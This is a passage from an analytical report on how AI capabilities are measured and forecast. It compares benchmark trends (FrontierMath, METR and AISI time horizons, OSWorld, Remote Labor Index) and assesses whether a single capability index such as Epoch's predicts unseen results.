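The best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro then scored 13%, GPT-5.2 Pro 31% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%, as Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, fourteen months after the launch, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

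That last score comes from a revised set of problems. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. A correct solution gets no credit if the reference answer is wrong, so the older scores were probably too low. In the extreme case, no model could get credit for any of those 19 problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers came from 29 valid problems instead of the 48 that Epoch scored, or 62% instead of 38%. The rise from there to Astra's score would then be 3.2 in log-odds instead of 4.2, so the revision could explain about a quarter of the jump.

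OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of the 48 problems, so its models could have had an unfair advantage. The older results show no sign of one. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those Epoch held back, and GPT-5.2 Pro's results were similar.

Tier 4 can't measure much further progress. Astra's 97.6% matches 40 correct answers out of 41, and one more would make its log-odds infinite. Mathematics still has harder problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, all unsolved in August 2026. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra scored 3%, which is consistent with a single capability scale because these problems are harder.

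### Software and cyber tasks

The measured speed of progress in software depends partly on the tasks METR uses. In January 2026, METR introduced a larger set of tasks and recalculated the horizons of existing models. This reduced the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied annual growth in horizons from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold (METR, 2026). The estimated horizon for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

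These tasks are also too easy to measure the newest models reliably. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as of October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 61 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR last logged an update in May, so its data can't show whether software progress sped up or slowed down in the second half of 2026.

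Measured growth also depends on the success rate used. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon at 50% success grew 2.4-fold, from 4.9 hours to 12 hours, while the horizon at 80% success grew 1.4-fold, from 49 minutes to 70 minutes. If models improved along a single scale, both horizons should grow by about the same factor. But the two models' confidence intervals overlap heavily, so this is weak evidence that reliability is lagging.

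The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measures time horizons on cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a computer system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these horizons at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 AISI estimated that they doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The newer estimate means 5.9-fold growth in a year instead of 2.8-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

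Part of the drop from 8 months to 4.7 is probably a revised estimate rather than a change in speed, because the February trend goes back to late 2024 and overlaps with the period behind the older figure. The later jump is hard to measure because AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take 8 hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

AISI applied its method to METR's software data and got a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Leaving out any one model moves the February cyber estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so these estimates don't show which field is improving faster. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites METR's 2025 finding that doubling rates were broadly similar across nine benchmark domains. Both results are consistent with a single capability dimension.

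The apparent speed of improvement also depends on how much computing models may use during a test. When AISI raised the cap in its cyber tests from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the trend for models released over the past year became about 60% steeper, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. A doubling time of 4 months would then become 2.5 months, and a year's growth would rise from 8-fold to 28-fold. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap cuts off the hardest tasks first, and newer models make better use of a large budget. Two domains can therefore seem to improve at different speeds because their testers chose different token budgets.

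In the same work, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, which counts against a strict single scale. Some of these reversals must be luck, since each model gets a limited number of attempts at a task. AISI hasn't yet published the details.

### Computer use and paid projects

Top scores on the original OSWorld test are close to the maximum. In August 2026, the best systems on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) completed 86% to 90% of the tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduces a successor and reports that its tasks take an agent more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original, and that the best model at first completed only 20.6% of them. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* reports that the median new task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

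Scores on the new test can be strict or partial. A strict score counts only tasks the model finishes completely, while a partial score gives credit for each correct step. The model that completed 20.6% of the tasks had a partial score of 54.8%. OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is also a partial score, on the subset of tasks that work offline. The like-for-like gain over about three months is therefore nearer 18 points, though comparing 72.6% with the strict 20.6% would make it look more than threefold. Steel.dev, which tracks such results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% partial and 41.7% strict, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading. Models have clearly improved at using computers, but these figures don't reliably show how fast.

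The Remote Labor Index covers longer work, with 240 freelance projects that took professionals a median of 11.5 hours, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's version. When the test appeared in late 2025, the best AI produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. By October 2026, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, a difference of one project.

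Better equipment produced part of this rise. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, models tested since the middle of 2026 had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticises each draft. Their budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, compared with at most $30 for earlier models. The Center reports that the critic improves results, but it hasn't yet measured how much the extra money adds.

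The Center also tried to calculate time horizons for these projects, but the method didn't work. In programming, models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. On the freelance projects, their success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed increased. Models can make digital art in minutes when a person would need hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. Human working time is therefore a poor measure of how difficult a task is for AI outside software. A single capability could still exist, but METR's time horizon could not be used to predict results on freelance projects.

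Results from other tests of professional work don't form a trend. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that judges on OpenAI's GDPval preferred Claude Opus 4.1's work to a professional's in 47% of cases, while the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects. The brief attributes the gap to GDPval's detailed instructions and self-contained tasks. A later version, GDPval-AA v2, rates models by Elo, and *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1861, more than 100 points above Fable 5. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, but the rating doesn't show how often a judge would prefer the model's work to a professional's, so it isn't comparable to the 47% result.

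Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional workflows, has the same problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% in OpenAI's table and 42.6% on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, so mixing the two sources could show a drop that never happened. Even a steady trend on such tests would be limited evidence about employment. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on them to accompany real usefulness, but find the tasks too self-contained to indicate that AI could take over whole jobs.

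FrontierMath Tier 4 and the Remote Labor Index each have results from three points in time, the minimum needed to apply the ratio rule.

| Date | Best score on Tier 4 | Best score on the Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 13% | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | 38% | 4.2% |
| September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | 97.6% | 20.8% |

In the first interval, log-odds rose by 1.4 in mathematics and 0.5 on the freelance projects, a ratio of 2.7. In the second interval, they rose by 4.2 and 1.8 respectively, a ratio of 2.3. Both gains grew by a similar factor, as one would expect if a single capability drove them.

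However, the data can't establish whether the ratio changed. The first gain on the freelance projects was four projects out of 240, which could easily be luck. If the flawed problems in Tier 4 lowered its earlier scores as much as they could have, mathematics' relative speed would have fallen by about half, from a ratio of 3.5 to 1.8.

### Perception

According to R&D World's summary of Stanford's AI Index, the top models score within 0.4 percentage points of the best human experts on MMMU, a set of questions about diagrams, charts and tables. Perception still has a reputation for improving slowly, largely because models read clocks far worse than people do.

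Some perceptual skills have improved quickly. From GPT-5.6 Sol to its successor GPT-6 Astra, the score on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right place on a screen, rose from 76.9% to 92.7%. On a test of converting images of string-quartet sheet music into digital notation, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI lists computer use, which includes finding buttons on a screen, as one of its main goals for GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has published a comparable series for reading clocks, so there is no single rate of improvement for perception that a forecaster could compare with the rate for mathematics.

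Newer visual tests may eventually show how quickly visual reasoning is improving. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for Humanity's Sixth Sense, a benchmark of intuitive reasoning about images and video, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 55.4% and GPT-6 Astra scores 53.6%, each with a margin of error of about 4 points. These are the first results, so there are no earlier scores to compare them with.

### Two releases on the same tests

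Comparing a model with its predecessor on identical tests keeps changes in the questions from affecting the result. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra has scores for two such pairs of models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The table below gives the gains in log-odds. If capability had a single dimension, Anthropic's gain should be the same fraction of OpenAI's on every test.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Gain | Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | Gain |
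|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% → 64.6% | 1.84 | 21.4% → 52.6% | 1.41 |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% → 41.4% | 1.16 | 17.4% → 31.4% | 0.78 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% → 57.9% | 0.84 | 44.5% → 55.8% | 0.45 |
| DeepSWE (software) | 72.7% → 74.1% | 0.07 | 69.9% → 67.4% | −0.12 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% → 97.6% | 2.12 | 87.8% → 87.8% | 0 |

On the first three tests, Anthropic's gain is between half and three-quarters of OpenAI's, which is roughly what a single capability dimension implies. Scores on DeepSWE barely changed for either company. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much weaker model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (19.1%), also scored 73.8% on DeepSWE, so DeepSWE may have a ceiling well below 100%.

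Mathematics did not follow the pattern of the first three tests. If it had, Fable 5.1 would have solved 39 or 40 of the 41 problems, but it solved 36, the same as Fable 5. OpenAI seems to have gained more in mathematics, relative to its other gains, than Anthropic did. This fits the older half of "Claudiness", the pattern in which Claude models do worse in hard mathematics than their general level predicts. But the evidence is a difference of three or four problems near the top of a saturated test, and it relies on figures that OpenAI published about a competitor.

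### Whether reasoning models sped up everything

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines a longer period, from before the first reasoning models to early 2026, using four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index built from WeirdML V2, the set of unusual machine-learning problems.

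For each measure, Epoch compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain point, measured its prediction error over the next six months, then added the next observation and repeated this. The procedure tests how well a curve forecasts, not just how well it fits past data.

Progress sped up on three of the four measures. For those three, the best predictions came from fitting two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch doesn't claim a precise growth rate.

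Progress on WeirdML didn't speed up, and a single straight line fitted it best. Saturation is an unlikely explanation, because Epoch corrected for guessing and for the highest achievable score. With a guessing rate of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, for example, a raw score of 81% becomes (81 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 80%.

WeirdML is the clearest case of a changed ratio among the trends. If a single capability had started to rise two to three times as fast, WeirdML should have sped up by the same factor, even if its discrimination is low. Epoch suggests that it didn't because the test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. If so, a single dimension would still not fit the trends, because skill with tools and repeated attempts would be partly separate from whatever WeirdML measures.

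WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest change in speed could go undetected. The other three measures don't independently confirm one another, because they all rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Epoch warns that developers have targeted these fields, where software can check the answers, so the acceleration "may not be as general as the headline numbers suggest".

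### What reasoning training was worth

About a year after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, Epoch AI estimated how much extra pre-training compute would have produced the same improvement over GPT-4o. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pre-training compute, found the amount of compute at which the curve matched o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, matching o1 would have taken about 9 times GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

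Epoch did the same for two mathematics benchmarks, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and for Anthropic's step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimated gains were equivalent to using 1 to 100 times the compute, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the model's training compute. For Claude, Epoch attributes roughly half the gain to the training and half to the longer thinking it allows, so a tenfold gain would be about threefold from each, multiplied together.

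If compute and reasoning training both worked only by raising a single capability C, the compute equivalent of reasoning training should be the same on every benchmark. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, it was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. However, Epoch has little data, so differences of this size could be noise. The pattern is also inconsistent, since OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH Level 5, while Claude models did the opposite.

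The benchmarks where reasoning didn't help are better evidence. Epoch compared pairs of models with and without reasoning on the benchmarks in its collection and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of them. Reasoning models scored far above the trend of other models on Mock AIME, but barely above it on GeoBench, which tests identifying where a photo was taken, and on a test of short fiction writing.

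Epoch suggests that reasoning helped less on fiction because fiction is hard to score, and less on GeoBench because GeoBench depends on vision. But it also notes that reasoning models did better on VPCT, which uses pictures too, and that several beat GPT-4.5, a larger model known for its writing, on AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers. A benchmark's subject was therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning would help.

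### Checkable answers

Andrej Karpathy argues that capabilities improve at different speeds because developers can train a model efficiently only where they can check its answers automatically. Programs can grade code and mathematics, but nobody has a comparable check for an essay or a consultant's advice. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* quotes him as saying, "The more a task/job is verifiable, the more amenable it is to automation".

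He also thinks that people who disagree about AI progress have often used different products. Some have tried a free chatbot or its voice mode, which may run an outdated model, while others use the newest paid models for programming. If so, part of the apparent unevenness is a difference between older and newer models, which a single capability scale can represent.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) provides a rough test of Karpathy's explanation. It examines 55 loops in which AI systems improve AI systems, across 22 domains, and ranks the domains by how automatically their work can be verified. Verifiability predicted where such loops existed even after controlling for the models' capability in the domain (partial correlation −0.67, negative because a higher rank means harder to verify). The correlation for capability, after controlling for verifiability, was weaker (0.45) and not statistically significant.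 With only 22 domains, the difference between these correlations could be due to chance.

Five domains stand out in that analysis: economics, clinical decision support, law, history and philosophy. Models score about as well on them as on domains where self-improvement has worked, but there is no automatic way to check practical work in these fields. If Karpathy is right, they are the most likely to fall behind an index driven up by gains in mathematics and code.

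Verifiability may also matter while a model is working, as well as during training. AISI found that extra compute helped most on tasks where an agent could check its own work, as in code, mathematics and hacking. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

But developers have also chosen to work on the tasks that a program can check, partly because customers pay for code and mathematical results impress people. The trends don't show how much each cause contributes. The Remote Labor Index is a partial counterexample, because its projects are so hard to check that an automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work where human judges accepted 6.25%. The best score still rose more than eightfold in about a year, though better equipment contributed to the gain.

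The most direct evidence for broad progress comes from ordinary office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on over 6,000 tasks derived from the US Department of Labor's list of occupations. They concluded that capabilities mostly rise gradually across many tasks at once, and found little sign of "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly masters a narrow group of tasks. This progress seems to extend to work that no program can grade. But the sample contains only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so the study can't show whether vision or computer use improved as quickly.

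## How well a single score predicts results it has not seen

A single score can ignore uneven progress and other real differences between models and still predict most of their results well enough to be useful. It can also fit past results closely and then fail on new ones. Fitting known results is the easiest task because those results were used to calculate the score. In a held-out test, researchers hide some results, fit the score to the rest, and check how well it predicts the hidden ones. Forecasting later models is harder than this because those models have no results to fit, and their developers may have changed how they train them.

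### Known scores and hidden scores

Ho and colleagues tried all three with the equation and the 1,324 scores used for the first version of Epoch's index. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means worse than guessing the average.

On known scores, R² averaged 0.71 across benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 across those with more than 40. To test how well the model predicts hidden scores, Ho and colleagues divided the data into ten parts, fitted nine of them, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part. The predictions had an R² of 0.86 and a mean squared error of 0.0098, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

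The higher R² covers all the benchmarks at once, so it partly reflects the fact that models do better on easy tests than on hard ones, and it does not show that hidden scores were easier to predict. The typical error is a better comparison. If Ho and colleagues calculated the AIC in the usual way for this kind of fit, it implies a typical error of about 7 points on known scores, so hiding the scores made the error around 40% larger.

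Near the middle of the curve, a 10-point miss equals about 2 index points on ARC-AGI, where scores climb steeply, and about 5 on WeirdML, where they climb slowly. The frontier has recently gained 14 index points a year, so the miss equals about two to four months of progress.

The test conditions favoured the index. Each model had about seven scores on average, so when the fit predicted a hidden score, it could still use most of the model's other results, often on similar benchmarks. It also estimated each benchmark's difficulty and discrimination from dozens of other models. The result therefore applies to a model that others have already tested, on a benchmark that already has a fitted curve.

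The choice of curve made almost no difference to these predictions. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% gave an R² of 0.87, and the S-shaped curve gave 0.86. However, their forecasts differ near 100%, because the straight line reaches 100% at a specific index value and the S-shaped curve only approaches it.

Some of the prediction errors, on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench, followed the split between developers described earlier. A forecaster who knows which company built a model can correct for this pattern as long as it lasts.

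Ho and colleagues also checked whether the benchmarks that developers advertise overstate models' capability. Among benchmarks from 2024 or later, they compared nine that a leading developer had reported results on with ten that none had. Models' capability was 0.12 units higher when estimated from the first group, or about 3 points on the published index. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a similar gap (the average p-value was 0.22), so the advertised benchmarks overstated capability slightly at most.

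An earlier approach used a few numbers per model instead of one. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed that a few principal components explain much of the variation in benchmark scores. According to Ho and colleagues, these components rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute within a model family. A developer could therefore estimate a large model's scores from those of smaller models in the same family. Among recent models, the extra numbers seem to add little, judging by Zhu's predictions and the MMLU audit.

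### Predicting METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are not part of the index, so they can test it on data that the fit did not use. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between index value and the logarithm of the time horizon on a random 60% of the models that had both, then predicted the horizons of the other 40%. The index had an R² of 0.85. Eighteen single benchmarks shared enough models with METR to repeat the test, and their median R² was 0.62.

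The figure for GPQA Diamond was 0.75. FrontierMath did better than the index, at 0.97, but with only about ten models, and high correlations are easy to get from so few. The figure for SWE-bench Verified was negative, although that benchmark tests software repair and METR's tasks are mostly software. One likely reason the index did better than GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified is that combining several tests partly cancels out luck and specialisation on individual ones.

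This success is weaker evidence of breadth than it seems. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that METR calculates horizons with almost the same equation as Epoch's. The chance that a model completes a task is σ(α(log h − log t)), where t is how long the task takes a person and h is the model's 50% time horizon. A model's horizon therefore follows closely from the share of METR's tasks it completes, and each additional 6% of tasks roughly doubles it. The test shows that a general index predicts ability at software tasks well, but it provides no evidence about pictures or other abilities far from software.

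The 40% of models were also a random selection, not the newest ones. Two later releases allow a real forecast. In the units of the original paper, where GPT-5 is at 2.65, the line is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

so a doubling takes 0.19 units, or about 4.5 points on the published index. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out after Ho and colleagues had collected their data. Epoch AI puts them at 150.0 and 155.0, which the line converts to horizons of 3.0 and 6.5 hours. METR measured 4.9 and 12 hours.

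Much of the shortfall comes from METR's change of tasks in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising both predictions by 55% gives 4.7 and 10 hours. The index predicted 2.2-fold growth between the two models, fairly close to the measured 2.4-fold. This is good evidence that a single score can forecast software horizons a few months ahead, though it rests on two models from one company, and METR's figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain.

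The conversion may drift over longer periods. According to Epoch AI, growth in the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% that October. If each doubling of the horizon corresponded to the same number of index points, both should have sped up by the same percentage. These figures imply that a doubling later corresponded to about a third more points (1.9 divided by 1.4 is about 1.36), although both estimates are uncertain.

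### Four numbers instead of one

Adding people to the data challenges the single number much more strongly. In September 2026, researchers published a four-axis extension of Epoch's index with human baselines. People score almost perfectly on puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single scale can produce both orders, as in the exam and clock example.

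The extension gives each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and gives each benchmark four weights, a₁ to a₄, which set how much each ability counts there. The expected score is

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where d is the benchmark's difficulty and g is the score that guessing would earn. Suppose a puzzle test has weights of 2 and 0.2 on the first two abilities, an exam has 0.2 and 2, both have a difficulty of 1, and guessing earns nothing. A person with abilities of 1.5 and −0.5 would score 87% on the puzzles and 15% on the exam. A model with abilities of 0 and 1.5 would score 33% and 88%.

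In this equation, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires every ability at once, as process overlap theory assumes, but the calculation did not converge. A mixture of the two versions converged only under heavy constraints and made less accurate predictions.

They named each of the four axes after the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on it. The data also included nine tiers of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. To forecast when models would reach each tier, the researchers extrapolated from a year and a half of recent progress by the best models on each axis. They ran the calculation ten times, and the runs split into two groups with different results.

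| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Forecast in six runs | Forecast in four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, WMDP (hazardous biology and chemistry) | Every human tier already passed | Nearly the same |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-bench Pro | Skilled generalists reached around September 2026, committees of experts passed by mid-2027 | Every human tier passed soon |
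| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Average people already passed, domain experts reached in spring 2027, top performers passed by mid-2028 | Average people not yet passed |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | None | None |

The researchers tested the extension by leaving out one score at a time and predicting it from the rest. Four axes predicted the hidden scores much better than one. The difference was about 1,000, with a standard error of 33, on a logarithmic measure of the probability each version gave those scores. But the one-axis version had to place people and AI models on the same scale, which was expected to fail. The test does not show how much four axes would improve predictions for AI models alone, and the factor studies suggest that the gain would be much smaller.

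Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, compared with about 19% in Ho and colleagues' data. The calculation must estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores, so many different sets of abilities and weights fit equally well. Without further assumptions, separate runs produced two different sets of axes.

The researchers therefore added two assumptions. The first is that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and a committee is at least as good as its members. The second is that each new model in a family, such as Claude Opus, is probably better than its predecessor, and by more when the gap between releases is longer. The first assumption alone left two competing sets of axes, and the runs agreed only when both were used. With three axes, the same assumptions still produced two answers.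 The two assumptions improved the leave-one-out result by 107, a small part of the gain over one axis, so the large margin does not depend on them, but the identity of the axes does.

Even with both assumptions, the two groups of runs fit the scores equally well. In the smaller group, the human tiers are on average 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis and 0.7 higher on fluid intelligence than in the larger group, and nearly the same on the science axis. The two groups lead to opposite conclusions about whether today's best models solve abstract puzzles better than the average person.

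The science result is more stable, but the axis measures scientific ability less well than its name suggests. Domain experts score 43% on WMDP's chemistry questions, against 81% for the best model, because the questions reward recall across a field. Every model since 2023 is above the human tiers on this axis, including models that nobody would call better scientists than an expert. People lead on the legacy axis, but nobody has run its old tests on a leading model, and the researchers made no forecast for that axis. This axis partly separates older models from newer ones, a form of the release-date problem that affects the general factor.

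### Forecasting the index itself

A single score is best suited to predicting its own future value. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points a year (11 to 16) on the published scale. Their data ended in mid-November 2025, so later releases test the trend. The forecasts below start from GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025.

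| Model | Release | Forecast for that date | Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 (154–155) | 155 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158 (156–159) | 159 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161 (159–163) | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 164 (162–167) | 166 |

For more than a year, the trend came within about 2 points of the best model, or two months of progress, and its misses were all underestimates. The highest score has since reached 173, according to Epoch AI's model page *GPT-5.2*. The trend had projected that level for around May 2027, or January 2027 at the top of the range.

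Part of that jump comes from changes in the index. The same page lists GPT-5.2 at 155, whereas Epoch's table of September 2026 had it at 153, so a refit can move an old model's score by about 2 points without any new tests of that model. The rest may be a real acceleration, but one high score is weak evidence of that. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, their method detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no change.

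The forecast error from uncertainty about the trend's slope grows in proportion to time. The 95% interval for the yearly gain is about 2.5 points either side of the estimate, so after three years the interval for the total gain is about 8 points either side. A change in the trend causes larger errors. Ho and colleagues put the pace at 0.35 units a year before spring 2024 and 0.69 after it. A forecaster who started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and assumed the slower pace would have expected 2.2 units in August 2025. GPT-5 scored 2.65 that month, about 10 index points higher, or nine months of progress. In their own test, which used data up to the start of September 2024, Ho and colleagues also underestimated progress, though they describe the error as slight.

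The choice of benchmarks also affects the forecast. When Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks a hundred times, the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units. But random removal roughly preserves the mix of subjects, whereas benchmark makers choose subjects deliberately. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that they design tests to separate current models, and that benchmarks since 2024 mostly test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the abilities that reasoning training improves most. These benchmarks have on average about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. If the equation's S-shaped curve is slightly wrong, joining old tests to steeper new ones could make steady progress look like an acceleration.

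This explanation also fits WeirdML, which showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so it has no join between old and new tests. Its steady trend may therefore be a sign of an artefact in the index as much as of a separate ability that reasoning training did not improve. The essay acknowledges that its evidence is far from conclusive.

These errors are tolerable for someone who wants only the index value a year ahead, because a few points is small compared with a yearly gain of 13 or 14. Converting the index into another measure, such as a time horizon, makes them much larger. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and obtained a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. An error of 0.11 units a year in the pace puts the index off by 0.33 units after three years, which changes the horizon by a factor of 3.4 under their formula. Their 17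 weeks also appear to count 24-hour days, since the formula gives about 2,800 hours, which is about 70 working weeks of 40 hours.

### Forecasting a new benchmark of a familiar kind

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict what next year's best model will score on a new coding benchmark. The index gives an estimate of the model's capability, but the benchmark's difficulty and discrimination are unknown until several models have taken it.

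A benchmark's discrimination, or how steeply its scores rise with capability, matters most for predicting future scores. If today's best model scores 10% and the index gains 14 points in a year, next year's best model should score 25% if the benchmark has WeirdML's discrimination of 0.08, and 68% if it has ARC-AGI's 0.21. Both values are realistic, since they come from benchmarks in the index, and knowing the model's exact capability would not narrow the range. Results from a few more models would narrow it, if those models cover a wide enough range of capability.

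Predictions based on a few early results can be far off, as they were for FrontierMath's Tier 4. On the corrected version of the test, GPT-5 Pro scored 20% at an index value of 151, and GPT-5.2 scored 32% at 155. An S-shaped curve through these two points has a discrimination of 0.16 and a difficulty of about 160. It predicts about 73% for GPT-6 Astra at 166, but Astra solved 97.6%. The two early scores were only 8 and 13 correct answers out of 41, so chance alone could explain the estimate of 0.16 even if the true discrimination were close to zero or twice as high.

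Ho and colleagues also warn that the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few of the scores on these benchmarks come from models that do well on them, so most of the data lie on the flat beginning of the curve. Forecasts of scores on new, hard benchmarks will therefore tend to be too low, as in the Tier 4 example.

The developer's specialisation is another source of error. The same curve predicts that Claude Opus 4.5, which has an index value of 152, would solve 23% of Tier 4 problems, but the model solved only 5%. Correcting for Claude's weakness in hard mathematics would have improved that forecast but worsened the one for Claude Fable 5, which solved 88% a few months later, although the curve predicted about 60%.

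A single index is good enough for this kind of forecast once models from across the difficulty range have taken the test. The forecast error should then be close to the 10 points that Ho and colleagues found when predicting hidden scores, and larger for a developer whose models have an unusual profile. Ho and colleagues suggest that when a benchmark depends on several abilities, it may be better to extend the benchmark's own trend than to use the index. That requires a benchmark old enough to have a trend, and many benchmarks reach their ceiling within a few years.

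### Forecasting when models match people at an unfamiliar task

The forecasts that attract most attention are dates, such as the year in which AI will match people at some job. If the task resembles nothing in the index, a forecaster needs to know three things that the index does not provide. They are where people stand on the task, how far the best model is behind them, and how quickly models improve at this task compared with the index. If the gap is worth G index points and the skill moves at a fraction s of the index's pace, the wait is

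years = G / (14s)

A 14-point gap takes one year to close if the skill improves as fast as the index (s = 1), two years at half that pace, and ten years at a tenth of it. The earlier estimates of nine months and two years for the clock-reading test both assumed s = 1 and differed only in the discrimination they assumed for the benchmark. If developers neglected clock reading, the wait could be much longer than two years.

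For familiar benchmarks, the fitted discrimination already reflects how fast the skill tends to improve. For an unfamiliar task, nobody has measured s, and it depends partly on what developers decide to train. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a logic score rose far more after logic training than after mathematics training. The index could rise by the same amount in a year whether or not developers worked on the task.

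Epoch's EBR-bench uses a complicated board game to test whether a model improves through repeated attempts, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that AI struggles with it. Most benchmarks in the index test each question separately, so the model can't learn from earlier attempts. A general improvement in capability might or might not carry over to the game, and one round of results can't show how quickly models are improving at it. The only way to find out whether progress on the game keeps pace with the index is to test later models on it.

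Forecasts can also be too low. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task a model can complete without writing out reasoning first. Its predecessor, *Think Fast*, used data from 2019 to April 2026 to predict that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had a horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the test was nearly too easy for the model, but even its low end is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

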